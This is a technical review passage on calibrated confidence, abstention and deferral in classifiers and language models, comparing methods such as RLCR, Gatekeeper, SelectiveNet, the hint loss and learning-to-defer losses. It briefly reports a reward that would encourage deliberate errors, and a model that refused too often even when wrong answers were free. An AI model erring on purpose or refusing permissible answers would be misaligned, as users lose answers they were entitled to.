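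This reward has no bonus for a right answer, so it would encourage deliberate errors if it also trained the answers. Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoid this by splitting each response in two. The model first writes an answer, which training treats as part of the question, and the reward applies only to the confidence that follows. The model states this confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and the reward limits q to between 0.001 and 0.999 because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity.

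Training Llama 3 8B, another small open model, on the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA reduced its ECE from 0.35 to 0.02 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while its accuracy stayed at 63%. A small classifier trained on the model's internal activations had an equally low ECE but a lower AUROC, 0.82. On medical exam questions, which it had not trained on, the model's ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11. On CommonsenseQA the ECE did not improve, although the AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

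Fixing the answers protects accuracy but prevents this training from improving them, so developers have to train for accuracy first. Damani and colleagues tested that order by training their right-or-wrong model further with only the Brier score. When they trained the whole response, accuracy fell to zero. When they trained only the analysis and the confidence, accuracy held at 62.0%, but the AUROC was 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. They suggest that the first stage may leave too little variety in the model's outputs for it to learn from, or that learning to answer and learning to assess the answer help each other.

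### The link to priced abstention

The earlier derivation of RLCR's reward summed the rewards for answering or abstaining over all thresholds. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* does the same with slightly different rewards: +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 2t − 1 for abstaining at threshold t. Averaged over t from 0 to 1, these exactly equal RLCR's rewards of 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one.

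At a confidence of 0.8, for example, the model answers at thresholds up to 0.8 and abstains at higher ones. Abstaining adds 0.16 to its average reward, so a right answer gets 0.8 + 0.16 = 0.96 and a wrong one gets −0.8 + 0.16 = −0.64.

Training on stated confidence is thus the same as training a model to decide whether to abstain at every threshold at once. The researchers first tried the more direct method of stating a randomly chosen threshold t in each training question, as OpenAI proposes for benchmarks, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. Qwen3-4B did not learn to adapt to the threshold. It refused about as often at every value, and too often even at t = 0, where a wrong answer carried no penalty. They attribute this to the noise that random thresholds add to training. The size of the penalties may also have contributed, since an error loses 99 points at t = 0.99, while the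 averaged reward for a single answer is never less than −1.

Averaging over all thresholds weights them equally, which may not match how people will use the model. If p is 0.95, stating 0.99 instead lowers expected reward by only 0.0016, but the difference matters to a user whose threshold is 0.97. The researchers therefore also tried weighting each threshold t in proportion to 1/(t(1 − t)), which gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. Excluding thresholds below ε and above 1 − ε keeps the average finite and produces a form of log score.

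This log score does not reward deliberate errors, because the averaging adds a large enough bonus for being right. Compared with an ordinary log score, the bonus is log((1 − ε)/ε), the smallest value that Damani and colleagues' condition allows when confidence must stay between ε and 1 − ε. If ε is 0.001, the bonus is 6.9, while the bonus that failed on the artificial task was 1.

After training on mathematics with the equal-weight reward, Qwen3-4B solved 39.5% of BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, and had an AUROC of 0.90. When trained with a right-or-wrong reward instead, it solved 36.1% and had an AUROC of 0.79. GPT-5 solved 68% but had an AUROC of 0.71. Qwen3-4B was therefore better than GPT-5 at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

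Some of this ability carried over to SimpleQA's factual questions, where training reduced the model's calibration error from 0.82 to 0.46, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. But the model got only 5.8% of the questions right, so an error of 0.46 means its stated confidence was still far too high.

The model was also trained to give a separate confidence for each step of a solution. The steps had no correctness labels, so training combined the step confidences into one number and scored it against whether the final answer was correct. Multiplying the confidences let the model stay overconfident about every step, since ten steps at 0.8 multiply to 0.11. Using the lowest confidence instead forced it to give a low number to at least one step in a solution that was likely to fail. This version separated right steps from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.74 for multiplication.

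### Gatekeeper: training a small model to hand over

A classifier can also express its self-assessment through its ordinary label probabilities, without stating a separate number. Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, used this idea for cascades, in which a small, cheap model answers the easy cases and defers the rest to a large one. Their loss, Gatekeeper, fine-tunes the small model after its normal training. It is

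α × (log loss on cases the model gets right) + (1 − α) × (distance from equal probabilities on cases it gets wrong).

Gatekeeper uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the small model's probabilities are from equal, so the divergence is zero when every label has the same probability. Suppose an X-ray shows pneumonia and the small model gives "healthy" a probability of 0.8. Gatekeeper pushes the model towards 0.5 for each label, whereas ordinary log loss would push it towards pneumonia. The model therefore learns to be unsure about the image rather than to classify it. After training, the system defers when the highest probability is below a threshold. For language models, Gatekeeper applies the loss to each word, and the system defers when the average entropy of the word probabilities is high.

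The trade-off parameter α sets how much training emphasises the cases that the model already gets right. It also changes how the model's probabilities relate to its accuracy. If a model with two labels is right on 70% of a group of similar images, the loss is lowest when its confidence is about 0.93 for α = 0.5 and about 0.61 for α = 0.1. The confidence can be used to rank cases for deferral, but it isn't an estimate of the chance that the model is right.

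Rabanser and colleagues measured deferral with a score that is 0 if the system picks the cases to defer at random and 1 if it defers every mistake before any correct answer. On image, language and combined image-language tasks, a low α gave the best deferral scores but made the small model less accurate. With Gemma models of 2 and 7 billion parameters, they report deferral scores about 7 times the untuned model's on one set of school science questions and about 10 times on another. Telling the small model to reply "N" when unsure did not reliably help. They compared Gatekeeper mainly with an untuned model, so these results don't show whether it beats other kinds of confidence training.

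*Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann, 2026) tested Gatekeeper on images with a fixed deferral threshold of 0.7. The large model alone was 94.1% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 77.1% on CIFAR-100.

| α | Deferral score, CIFAR-10 | System accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Deferral score, CIFAR-100 | System accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 58.4% | 0.99 | 68.7% |
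| 0.3 | 0.79 | 87.8% | 0.80 | 70.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 90.0% | 0.75 | 72.9% |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 92.2% | 0.67 | 74.4% |

The settings with the best deferral scores produced the least accurate systems. At α = 0.1, the CIFAR-10 system was less accurate than the small model alone had been before tuning (75.2%). The deferral score measures how well a system finds the small model's mistakes, so it can be high even when the small model makes many more mistakes. A developer should therefore choose α by the accuracy and cost of the whole system.

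On CIFAR-10, the system with α = 0.9 deferred about half the images and used about 60% of the large model's energy. Mitra and colleagues also report a tenfold saving on CIFAR-100, but that system sent 79% of images to the large model, so the saving is hard to believe.

They then degraded the test images without retraining either model. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, the deferral score fell from 0.69 to about 0.35, even though the large model was still much more accurate than the small one. When image quality declined gradually over a sequence of frames, the system deferred 34% to 39% of the time instead of 51%, and its accuracy fell from 92% to between 80% and 85%. Training with Gatekeeper had made the small model unsure about the kinds of clean image it got wrong, but not about blurred images.

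## Training an ordinary model and applying a threshold

The oldest method trains a model as usual and applies a threshold afterwards. For example, an X-ray classifier is trained with ordinary log loss and, once in use, defers whenever its highest label probability falls below the threshold. Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Better Selective Classification*, trace the idea in neural networks back to 1989, when LeCun and colleagues decided which handwritten digits to reject using the network's highest output, its second-highest output and the gap between them. The usual confidence score today is the highest probability alone.

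### The case for a plain threshold

If abstaining carries a fixed penalty, Chow's rule depends only on p, the probability that the model's answer is right. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimizing it makes the predicted label probabilities equal the true ones. The highest of these probabilities is then p, and an extra output could not improve the decisions.

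The same model also works for every deferral penalty. A hospital with a deferral penalty of 0.1 sets the threshold at 0.9. If radiologists become scarce and the penalty rises to 0.3, the hospital lowers the threshold to 0.7 without retraining the network. Reinforced Hesitation requires a new training run for each penalty on wrong answers, and SelectiveNet requires one for each coverage level. Feng and colleagues took 2.75 days to train each SelectiveNet on 100 ImageNet classes, so the ten coverage levels they tested would take almost four weeks on one graphics card.

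The probabilities don't have to be calibrated if a developer tunes the threshold on labelled images held out from training, and some tuning procedures also give a statistical guarantee. A low AUROC doesn't prove that the probabilities are faulty. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) simulated a model whose confidence equalled its true chance of being right on every case, and its AUROC was only 0.82.

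A separately trained selector can fail on new images even when the classifier doesn't. Feng and colleagues found that SelectiveNet's selector rejected some images that its classifier got right with high confidence, and accepted others that the classifier got wrong with low confidence.

### When a simple model is unsure in the wrong place

This argument assumes that the model can represent the true probabilities. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri gave a counterexample in 2016 for when it can't. The cases lie along a line, and the best classifier switches from one label to the other at a single point. The cases worth rejecting are all at one end of the line, far from that point. A threshold on the classifier's score rejects the cases nearest the switching point first, so it can't reject only the cases at that end.

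Suppose a simple classifier predicts pneumonia when a measurement, x, is above a cut-off, and training can adjust only the cut-off. Patients' values of x are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Every patient above 0.6 has pneumonia, nobody between 0.3 and 0.6 has it, and half of the patients below 0.3 have it. The best cut-off is 0.6, which gives the wrong answer for 15% of patients. If confidence grows with distance from the cut-off, it is highest for patients near 0, where the classifier is right only half the time.

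Suppose each deferral adds a loss of 0.2. The average loss per patient is then 0.06 if the model defers everyone below 0.3, and 0.15 if it answers every case. No threshold on the distance from 0.6 does better than answering every case, because deferring even one ambiguous patient would mean also deferring everyone between 0.3 and 0.9, all of whom the classifier gets right. Cortes and colleagues therefore train a separate rejection function together with the classifier. That function could learn to reject patients below 0.3.

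A large network could learn to give these patients a probability of 0.5, and a threshold would then work. The objection matters most for small models, such as a linear classifier or the first stage of a cascade. This is consistent with Mozannar and Sontag's finding that a linear classifier gained from adapting to its expert.

### When the target's errors vary

A threshold on the model's own confidence also doesn't account for the reliability of the person or model that receives the deferred cases, so it can send the wrong cases to a radiologist who reads some kinds of image better than others. Jitkrittum and colleagues examined this problem in 2023 for cascades of a small and a large model. A confidence threshold ranks cases correctly for deferral only if the benefit of deferring rises as the small model's confidence falls.

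Jitkrittum and colleagues found that confidence thresholds often work well but can fail in three situations: when the large model is good at only some kinds of input, when some labels are wrong, and when the test data differ from the training data. A developer can address these failures by fitting a small extra model to predict when deferring will help, without retraining either original model. The separate models in Mozannar and Sontag's tests worked in much the same way, and with plenty of data they came close to matching joint training on CIFAR-10. The objection is therefore stronger against relying on the model's own confidence alone than against adding a deferral rule after training.

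### What an extra confidence head can add

In *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) proved that if a second model can predict a classifier's loss better than the classifier's own probabilities do, the classifier must be miscalibrated on some group of inputs that the second model can identify.

Suppose a classifier gives pneumonia a probability of 0.7. Its squared loss is 0.09 if the patient has pneumonia and 0.49 if not, so the expected loss under its own probabilities is 0.21. Now suppose that among images from one old scanner, only half of the patients given 0.7 have pneumonia. The average loss on those images is 0.29, and a second model that can identify the scanner can learn to predict this. But the second model has also identified a group for which the classifier's probability should have been 0.5. Once that probability is corrected, the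 classifier's expected loss and average loss on those images are both 0.25, so the second model no longer predicts the loss any better.

The proof depends on a short identity. Let p be the probability given to pneumonia, and let y be 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not. The gap between the actual squared loss and the classifier's own estimate is

(y − p)² − p(1 − p) = (1 − 2p)(y − p).

A second model that predicts this gap must therefore also predict y − p, the error in the probability. At p = 0.5 the gap is always zero, because the loss is 0.25 whichever label is correct. So a classifier that gives everyone a probability of 0.5 predicts its own loss perfectly, although it is useless and may be badly calibrated.

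Gollakota and colleagues measure the second model's advantage, A, as the reduction in mean squared error when predicting the loss. They compare it with the classifier's multicalibration error, M, which measures miscalibration across all the groups that the second model could pick out. A is at most 2M, so an M of 0.01 limits the advantage to 0.02. Conversely, some model in a slightly larger family of second models has an advantage of at least M², which is 0.01 when M is 0.1.

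This implies that when a network has an extra head that predicts the loss from the network's own internal features, either the head adds little to the label probabilities or its disagreement with them shows how to improve them. Ideally, the head would be redundant by the end of training, though it may help along the way by showing where the probabilities are wrong. ConfidNet and the hint loss both use such a head, but neither trains it to predict squared loss, so the theorem applies to them only loosely. The theorem also covers only classification with two labels, although the researchers expect many of their results to extend to more.

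A second model can have an advantage if it has information the classifier lacks. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses an X-ray classifier built elsewhere but also has its patients' medical histories. These histories could improve both the prediction of the classifier's loss and the diagnosis.

They tested the theory on two customer datasets, one on credit-card default and one on bank marketing. They trained six kinds of classifier and measured calibration in 13 to 15 subgroups defined by features such as occupation, education and gender. They then trained four kinds of second model to predict each classifier's squared loss. The second models' advantage grew with the worst calibration error in any subgroup. For logistic regression, random forests and small neural networks, which were well calibrated from the start, the advantage was negligible even within subgroups.

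A result from Gollakota and colleagues also supports the claim that a single model can serve every user. They show how to train one classifier whose own estimates come close to those of the best second model for an infinite family of loss functions, so nobody has to train a new head for each loss.

### Better selection or a better classifier

Tests on images initially seemed to favour learned abstention, but in a later comparison its advantage was already present before the networks rejected anything. Huang and colleagues reported that at 95% coverage on CIFAR-10, Self-Adaptive Training misclassified 3.37% of accepted images, compared with 4.55% for a plain threshold. When Feng and colleagues ran both methods themselves, the error rates were 3.73% and 4.35% at 95% coverage, and 5.91% and 6.61% at full coverage. The gap was therefore slightly smaller with rejection than without it.

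Feng and colleagues separated the effect of training from that of selection by taking networks trained with SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training and ignoring their selection outputs. Instead, they accepted the images whose highest label probability was largest. For the two methods with an abstain label, they first recomputed the probabilities over the real labels. The table shows the error rate among accepted images on the set of 100 ImageNet classes, averaged over three runs. "Own" means the method's own selection output.

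| Coverage | Ordinary network, threshold | SelectiveNet, own | SelectiveNet, threshold | Deep Gamblers, own | Deep Gamblers, threshold | Self-Adaptive, own | Self-Adaptive, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14.3% | 13.8% | 13.8% | 13.5% | 13.5% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| 90% | 9.0% | 9.4% | 7.9% | 8.4% | 8.1% | 8.8% | 8.0% |
| 80% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 4.5% | 5.2% | 4.5% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 3.3% | 2.6% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
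| 50% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 0.9% |

Replacing the three methods' own selection outputs with a threshold lowered their error rates at every coverage below 100% in the table. At 80% coverage, the ordinary network with a threshold also had a lower error rate than all three methods with their own selection outputs, even though it was the least accurate at full coverage. The lowest error rates came from training with one of the three methods and then applying a threshold.

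Feng and colleagues conclude that the special losses produced better classifiers, but that their selection outputs made the results worse. They recommend training with one of these losses and then discarding the selection output. A single model can then still serve any abstention penalty, but it can't be an ordinary model that somebody has already trained.

SelectiveNet also failed at low coverage. Its error rate was 49% at 20% coverage and rose to 99% at 10% coverage, no better than guessing among 100 classes. Feng and colleagues suggest that at such low target coverage, the network can ignore nearly all its training images without raising the loss much.

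The results were less clear on CIFAR-10. With Deep Gamblers at 70% coverage, the error rate was 0.30% using the reserve and 0.43% using the threshold, a difference of about nine of the 7,000 accepted images. At 90% coverage, the threshold was better, at 2.16% against 2.27%. Feng and colleagues consider such differences too small to support a conclusion, so they moved to harder data sets. On Food101, a set of food photographs, switching Self-Adaptive Training to a threshold cut its error rate at 70% coverage from 4.9% to 3.5%.

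They also added a small penalty on the entropy of the label probabilities, which encourages a network to be more confident. On the 100 ImageNet classes at 80% coverage, this lowered the error rate from 4.5% to 3.9% for Self-Adaptive Training with a threshold. The penalty makes the loss improper, but the effect is tiny at the weight they used, 0.01. With two labels and a true probability of 0.7, for example, the best output becomes about 0.702.

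### How the hint loss did in a wider comparison

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared methods that different research groups had mostly tested separately. Nobody had previously compared ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers and the hint loss with one another.

They argue that AUROC can mislead when a method changes how the classifier learns. Each method is then tested on a different set of errors, and a method can raise its AUROC by adding mistakes that are easy to detect. They instead use the area under the risk-coverage curve, which averages the error rate among accepted images over all thresholds. This measure improves with both a more accurate classifier and a better ranking. The table gives it as errors per 1,000 accepted images, so lower is better. The test images come from the same source as the training images, and the networks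 are fairly small.

| Data set | Plain threshold | Threshold with dropout | ConfidNet | Deep Gamblers' reserve | Hint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (wildlife photographs) | 62.3 | 52.6 | 143 | 101 | 95.8 |
| BREEDS (ImageNet photographs) | 8.2 | 7.8 | 8.3 | 11.0 | 9.7 |
| CAMELYON (tissue slides) | 10.1 | 6.9 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 33.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.32 | 5.39 | 5.22 |
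| SVHN | 4.85 | 4.75 | 4.81 | 5.68 | 7.27 |

The hint loss narrowly beat every other method in the table on CIFAR-10, one of the two data sets DeVries and Taylor used to develop it. It did worse than the plain threshold on the other five data sets, with more than three times as many errors on CAMELYON. Because the measure combines accuracy and ranking, these results don't show whether the hint loss produced a worse classifier or a worse confidence measure.

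Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no method from the literature beat thresholds on the highest probability across a realistic range of conditions. However, their thresholds include a version with Monte Carlo dropout, which takes far more computation because it averages 50 runs of the network. The plain threshold and ConfidNet each did better than the other on three of the six data sets, although the largest difference by far was on iWildCam, where ConfidNet did worse. On CAMELYON, ConfidNet and the gambler's reserve each made at most half as many errors as the plain threshold. The reserve lost this advantage on a shifted set of slides, where it made 218 errors per 1,000 and the plain threshold made 143.

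Dropout also explains an apparent conflict with Corbière and colleagues, who found that ConfidNet detected errors better than thresholds with dropout did. Jaeger and colleagues reproduced that finding when they measured detection alone. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and it left fewer undetected errors overall on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

Jaeger and colleagues trained networks with the gambler's loss, but ignored the abstain output and used a threshold with dropout instead. This gave the best results among the small networks on three of the six data sets. It agrees with Feng and colleagues' finding that the gain from such training comes from the trained classifier rather than its abstain output.

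On unfamiliar images, the hint loss kept only a small part of the advantage that DeVries and Taylor had reported. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and house numbers as the unfamiliar images, it had 420 errors per 1,000, compared with 429 for the plain threshold. With a CIFAR-100 classifier, it did worse than the threshold, at 617 compared with 533. It also did worse on blurred or otherwise corrupted images of familiar kinds, at 97.5 compared with 93.0 on CIFAR-10 and 327 compared with 289 on CIFAR-100.

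Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each test measured. DeVries and Taylor counted how many unfamiliar images were accepted at a single threshold. Jaeger and colleagues averaged over all thresholds and also accounted for the classifier's accuracy. They object to tests that only measure how well a detector identifies unfamiliar images, because such tests reward it for accepting familiar images that the classifier gets wrong. So a confidence measure can be good at spotting house numbers among photographs of animals and still be poor at finding the classifier's mistakes.

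They also found that rounding may make a plain threshold look worse than it is. When a network is very confident, standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds many of its highest probabilities to exactly 1, so the ranking among those images is lost. For a vision transformer, a larger type of network, already trained on ImageNet, this lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.95 to 0.86, and 16-bit arithmetic lowered it to 0.69. Computing the probabilities in 64 bits avoids the problem.

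### Many scores from one trained network

A developer can apply the threshold to a score other than the highest label probability, and can switch scores without retraining the model. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* compares about 20 scores computed from trained networks. Scores based on the label probabilities were best at finding errors on familiar kinds of image. On more unfamiliar images, small networks did better with scores based on their internal features, such as those that compare an image with its nearest neighbours in the training set.

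The study also lists the best training method for 36 combinations of training and test images, choosing the best available score each time. With a single run of the network, the gambler's loss was best in 22 combinations, ordinary training in 9 and the hint loss in 5. The hint loss's five were all for networks trained on CIFAR-100. With dropout, ordinary training was best in 24, the gambler's loss in 8 and the hint loss in 4.

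The gambler's loss had more chances to get the best result because the researchers tried it with several payoffs. Many of the winning margins were also small. On CIFAR-100's own test images, the hint-loss network had the best single-run result, 54.4 on a variant of the risk-coverage measure (lower is better), while the best network with dropout reached 52.6. A hint-loss network's best result may not have come from using its learned confidence, c, so these wins show only that the loss can train a useful network. In Jaeger and colleagues' test, which did use c, the hint loss did much worse than a plain threshold on CIFAR-100.

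### Medical images

Bernhardt and colleagues ran a similar comparison of nine confidence scores on six medical data sets, which covered colon tissue, kidney cells, abdominal CT scans, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and photographs of the retina. The scores included the highest label probability, ConfidNet, Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles, which average several networks. None of the other scores consistently beat the highest label probability. The benchmark did not include the hint loss or any loss for abstaining.

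They chose the opposite kind of measure from Jaeger and colleagues. They used AUROC and, where possible, applied every score to the same classifier, so that a more accurate classifier wouldn't make its confidence score look better. Ensembles, for example, were more accurate than single networks but not consistently better at detecting their own mistakes. The highest label probability was hard to beat in both benchmarks, which is reassuring because they test confidence scores differently.

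Applying a threshold to an ordinary model is still far from a complete safeguard. The AUROC was above 0.75 on every data set, well above chance. But when Bernhardt and colleagues set the threshold to accept 80% of correct predictions, they also accepted a large share of the wrong ones on most data sets. To catch most of the errors, a hospital would have to send a doctor many cases that the model had classified correctly.

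### Why thresholds are harder to use with language models

The case for thresholding is weaker for language models, because pretraining with log loss gives them probabilities for words rather than answers. For example, a model divides its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", even though they are the same answer.

The second stage of training can then remove the link between the model's output probabilities and its accuracy. Suppose a model gives each possible answer a with probability π_a, and that answer is right with probability p_a. If the model earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its expected reward is the sum of π_a·p_a over all answers. This is highest when the model always gives the answer most likely to be right, even if that answer is right only 40% of the time. So the reward is not a proper scoring rule for the output probabilities, and the closer training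 gets to the optimum, the less information those probabilities carry about p_a.

A developer can instead train a separate classifier to judge the finished model's answers, then apply a threshold to the classifier's output. In Damani and colleagues' tests, such a classifier ranked answers better than RLCR on mathematics, but one trained on HotpotQA did much worse than RLCR on other tasks.

Running an ordinary model many times, as Monte Carlo dropout does, can also replace special training. In Lu and colleagues' translation test, as in the image tests, this method did about as well as a learned confidence but needed much more computation.

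## Whether the learned confidence is a probability

Chow's rule needs the probability that an answer is right. A plain threshold uses the highest label probability for this, while other methods use a hint size, a reserve, a "defer" output or a stated confidence. An example shows what each number means. A large group of X-rays look identical to the network, so it can't memorise their labels. A share η of them show pneumonia and the rest are healthy. If η is above one-half, the best answer is always "pneumonia", which is right with probability η.

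Ordinary log loss is lowest when the network gives pneumonia a probability of η, but several of the other losses are lowest at a different number.

### The hint loss

DeVries and Taylor mainly tested how well c separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones, which doesn't require c to be a probability.

The earlier formula for the best c treated each image separately, but here the network must choose one p and one c for the whole group. The calculation below isn't DeVries and Taylor's. It assumes two labels, a hint on every image and a fixed λ below 1. If p is the probability that the network gives pneumonia, the average loss is

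−η log(1 − c + cp) − (1 − η) log(1 − cp) − λ log c.

The first term comes from the images that show pneumonia and the second from the healthy ones. For a given c, the two mixed probabilities, 1 − c + cp and 1 − cp, always add up to 2 − c. Log loss is lowest when they divide this total in the ratio η to 1 − η, but neither can exceed 1. When η is above (1 + λ)/2, the first one reaches that limit, so p goes to 1. The best c is then

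c = λ / (λ + 1 − η).

When η is between ½ and (1 + λ)/2, c stays at 2λ/(1 + λ), and p is ½ + (η − ½)/λ. The table shows the results for λ = 0.1. The last two columns give the results under DeVries and Taylor's half-batch rule, assuming images without hints incur no penalty.

| Share with pneumonia, η | c, hints on every image | p, hints on every image | c, hints on half | p, hints on half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
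| 0.99 | 0.91 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.52 |

So c never falls as η rises, which makes it usable for ranking, but it doesn't equal η. With hints on every image, a c of 0.5 means the chance of error equals λ, here 10%. A hospital with a deferral penalty of 0.2 should let the model answer whenever its chance of being right is above 0.8. If the hospital applied 0.8 directly to c, it would defer every image with more than a 2.5% chance of error.

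When p has reached 1, the chance of error can be recovered as

1 − η = λ(1 − c)/c.

For c = 0.25 and λ = 0.1, this gives 0.3. The hospital's threshold on c should therefore be λ/(λ + 0.2), or about 0.33.

With hints on every image, the label probabilities become overconfident because c already prevents large losses. A developer who ignored c and used p would see a p of 1 whether the network was right 99% or 70% of the time. The half-batch rule largely prevents this, since a p of 1 would make the loss infinite on healthy images without hints, but it also makes the recovery formula only approximate.

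The moving λ causes another difficulty, because it adjusts to hold the average of −log c at the budget. With a budget of 0.3, a typical c is about 0.74 however accurate the network is. If every image had a 10% chance of error, λ would settle near 0.29, and if every image had a 1% chance, it would settle near 0.03, but c would be 0.74 in both cases. A developer can therefore use the learned confidence to compare images within one network, but can't use it to judge the network's overall accuracy without also knowing the final λ. DeVries and Taylor suggest a larger budget for noisier data, but choosing one would require some idea of the noise in advance.

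### The gambler's reserve

In the gambler's loss, suppose the network bets only on pneumonia and keeps a reserve r. It ends with o − (o − 1)r if the patient has pneumonia and with r if not. The average logarithm is

η log(o − (o − 1)r) + (1 − η) log r,

which is highest at

r = o(1 − η)/(o − 1),

provided η is above 1/o. The reserve is thus the chance of error multiplied by a constant. At o = 1.5 the constant is 3, so a reserve of 0.6 means a 20% chance of error. This is easier to convert than c, because the payoff o is fixed before training and doesn't move.

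The conversion fails when a second label is also worth a bet. With a payoff of o, this happens if that label has more than 1/(o − 1) of the probability left after the most likely label. It can't happen when o is 2 or less, but when o is 2.6 it happens above 62.5% of the remaining probability.

Suppose one handwritten digit has probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for three labels, and another has 0.5 for one label and 0.1 for each of five others. The best guess is right half the time for both. At o = 2.6, the best reserve is 0.43 for the first digit and 0.81 for the second, because on the first digit the network can also bet on the label with probability 0.4. No formula can recover the chance of being right from the reserve alone.

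Liu and colleagues point out that anyone who has the label probabilities can calculate the best reserve from the Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard equations for an optimum under constraints, without training a network to produce it. In theory, the reserve therefore adds no information to correct label probabilities.

Trained networks don't seem to get close to this optimum. Feng and colleagues found that on harder data sets, the top label's share of the bets ranked images better than the reserve did. At the optimum, that share would be useless for ranking when only one label is worth a bet, because it would be 1 whether η is 0.7 or 0.99.

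### Experts who seem to be right more than 100% of the time

With Mozannar and Sontag's extra-label loss, a developer can estimate the expert's chance of being right, e, as s_defer/(1 − s_defer). Since e is at most 1, s_defer should never exceed 0.5, but the network's outputs only have to add up to 1, so s_defer can exceed 0.5 on a new image. An output of 0.55 implies that the expert is right 122% of the time. Small errors also matter just below 0.5, where increasing s_defer from 0.45 to 0.49 raises the expert's estimated accuracy from 82% to 96%.

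*Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2023) showed that an error in the network's output for one expert can distort the estimates for the others. The estimated probability that an expert is right is the network's output for that expert divided by one minus the sum of its outputs for all the experts. If two experts are each right 90% of the time, the best output for each is 0.32. If the network gives the first expert 0.37 instead, the estimate for the second rises from 0.90 to 1.04, even though the output for the second hasn't changed.

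Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, traced the problem to the symmetry of the extra-label loss, which treats "defer" exactly like a label. But the label probabilities must add up to 1, while the expert's accuracy is a separate number that can be anywhere from 0 to 1. They proved that every symmetric loss of this kind leads to estimates of the expert's accuracy with no upper limit. Cutting estimates above 1 down to 1 doesn't help much, because 1 still implies that the expert never makes a mistake.

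### Two repairs

*Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) replaced the shared outputs with a separate output for each yes-or-no question. For the X-rays, one output estimates whether "pneumonia" is correct, another whether "healthy" is correct, and a third whether the radiologist will be right. The network converts each raw score g into a number between 0 and 1 using 1/(1 + exp(−g)).

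Each question has its own log loss, so the best outputs are the true probabilities, and choosing the largest one still gives the best decision. But the label outputs no longer have to add up to 1, so the network could give 0.8 to pneumonia and 0.4 to healthy. Verma and Nalisnick consider this the main drawback, and say the method might also do worse when data is scarce or some classes are much rarer than others.

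Cao and colleagues instead changed the softmax, the function that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities. The softmax converts each score into a positive weight and divides it by the sum of all the weights. Their asymmetric version divides each label's weight by the sum of the label weights alone, and divides the "defer" weight by the sum of all the weights except the largest label weight.

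Suppose three labels have weights of 7, 2 and 1, and "defer" has a weight of 12. The label probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The expert's estimated accuracy is the "defer" weight divided by the sum of all the weights except the largest label weight, or 12/(2 + 1 + 12) = 0.8. If the "defer" weight were 7, the estimate would be 7/10 = 0.7, equal to the probability of the most likely label. The largest weight always has the largest probability, and the estimate can't exceed 1. The training loss adds the log loss for the label to a log loss for whether the expert was right, so the label probabilities and the estimated accuracy are both correct when the loss is minimized.

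Cao and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-100 and on two data sets with human or human-based decisions. For CIFAR-100, they used simulated experts who knew some of the 100 classes and guessed on the rest. The table shows the calibration error (ECE) of the estimated expert accuracy, averaged over five runs. For the two symmetric losses, Cao and colleagues first limited the estimates to between 0 and 1.

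| Expert | Extra-label loss | Symmetric one-vs-all | Verma and Nalisnick's one-vs-all | Asymmetric softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% right on 20 classes | 0.049 | 0.052 | 0.044 | 0.046 |
| 94% right on 60 classes | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.073 | 0.060 |
| 75% right on 20 classes | 0.051 | 0.056 | 0.048 | 0.043 |
| 75% right on 60 classes | 0.187 | 0.075 | 0.061 | 0.056 |
| Hate speech | 0.040 | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.015 |
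| ImageNet-16H (noisy photographs) | 0.229 | 0.117 | 0.116 | 0.081 |

Both repairs had a lower calibration error than the extra-label loss in every row. On CIFAR-100, the gap was wider when the expert knew more classes. Symmetry can't be the whole explanation, because a one-vs-all loss that treats "defer" as another label did almost as well as Verma and Nalisnick's version on the last two data sets. Its estimates also have no upper limit.

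Overestimating the expert also leads to too much deferral. With the expert who was 94% right on 60 classes, the extra-label system answered 40% of images itself, compared with 85% for the asymmetric softmax. The two systems had similar error rates, at 18.7% and 19.3%. With several experts, Verma and colleagues found trade-offs in practice between the softmax and one-vs-all losses, even though their theory favours one-vs-all.

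### Stated confidence: one optimum, different results

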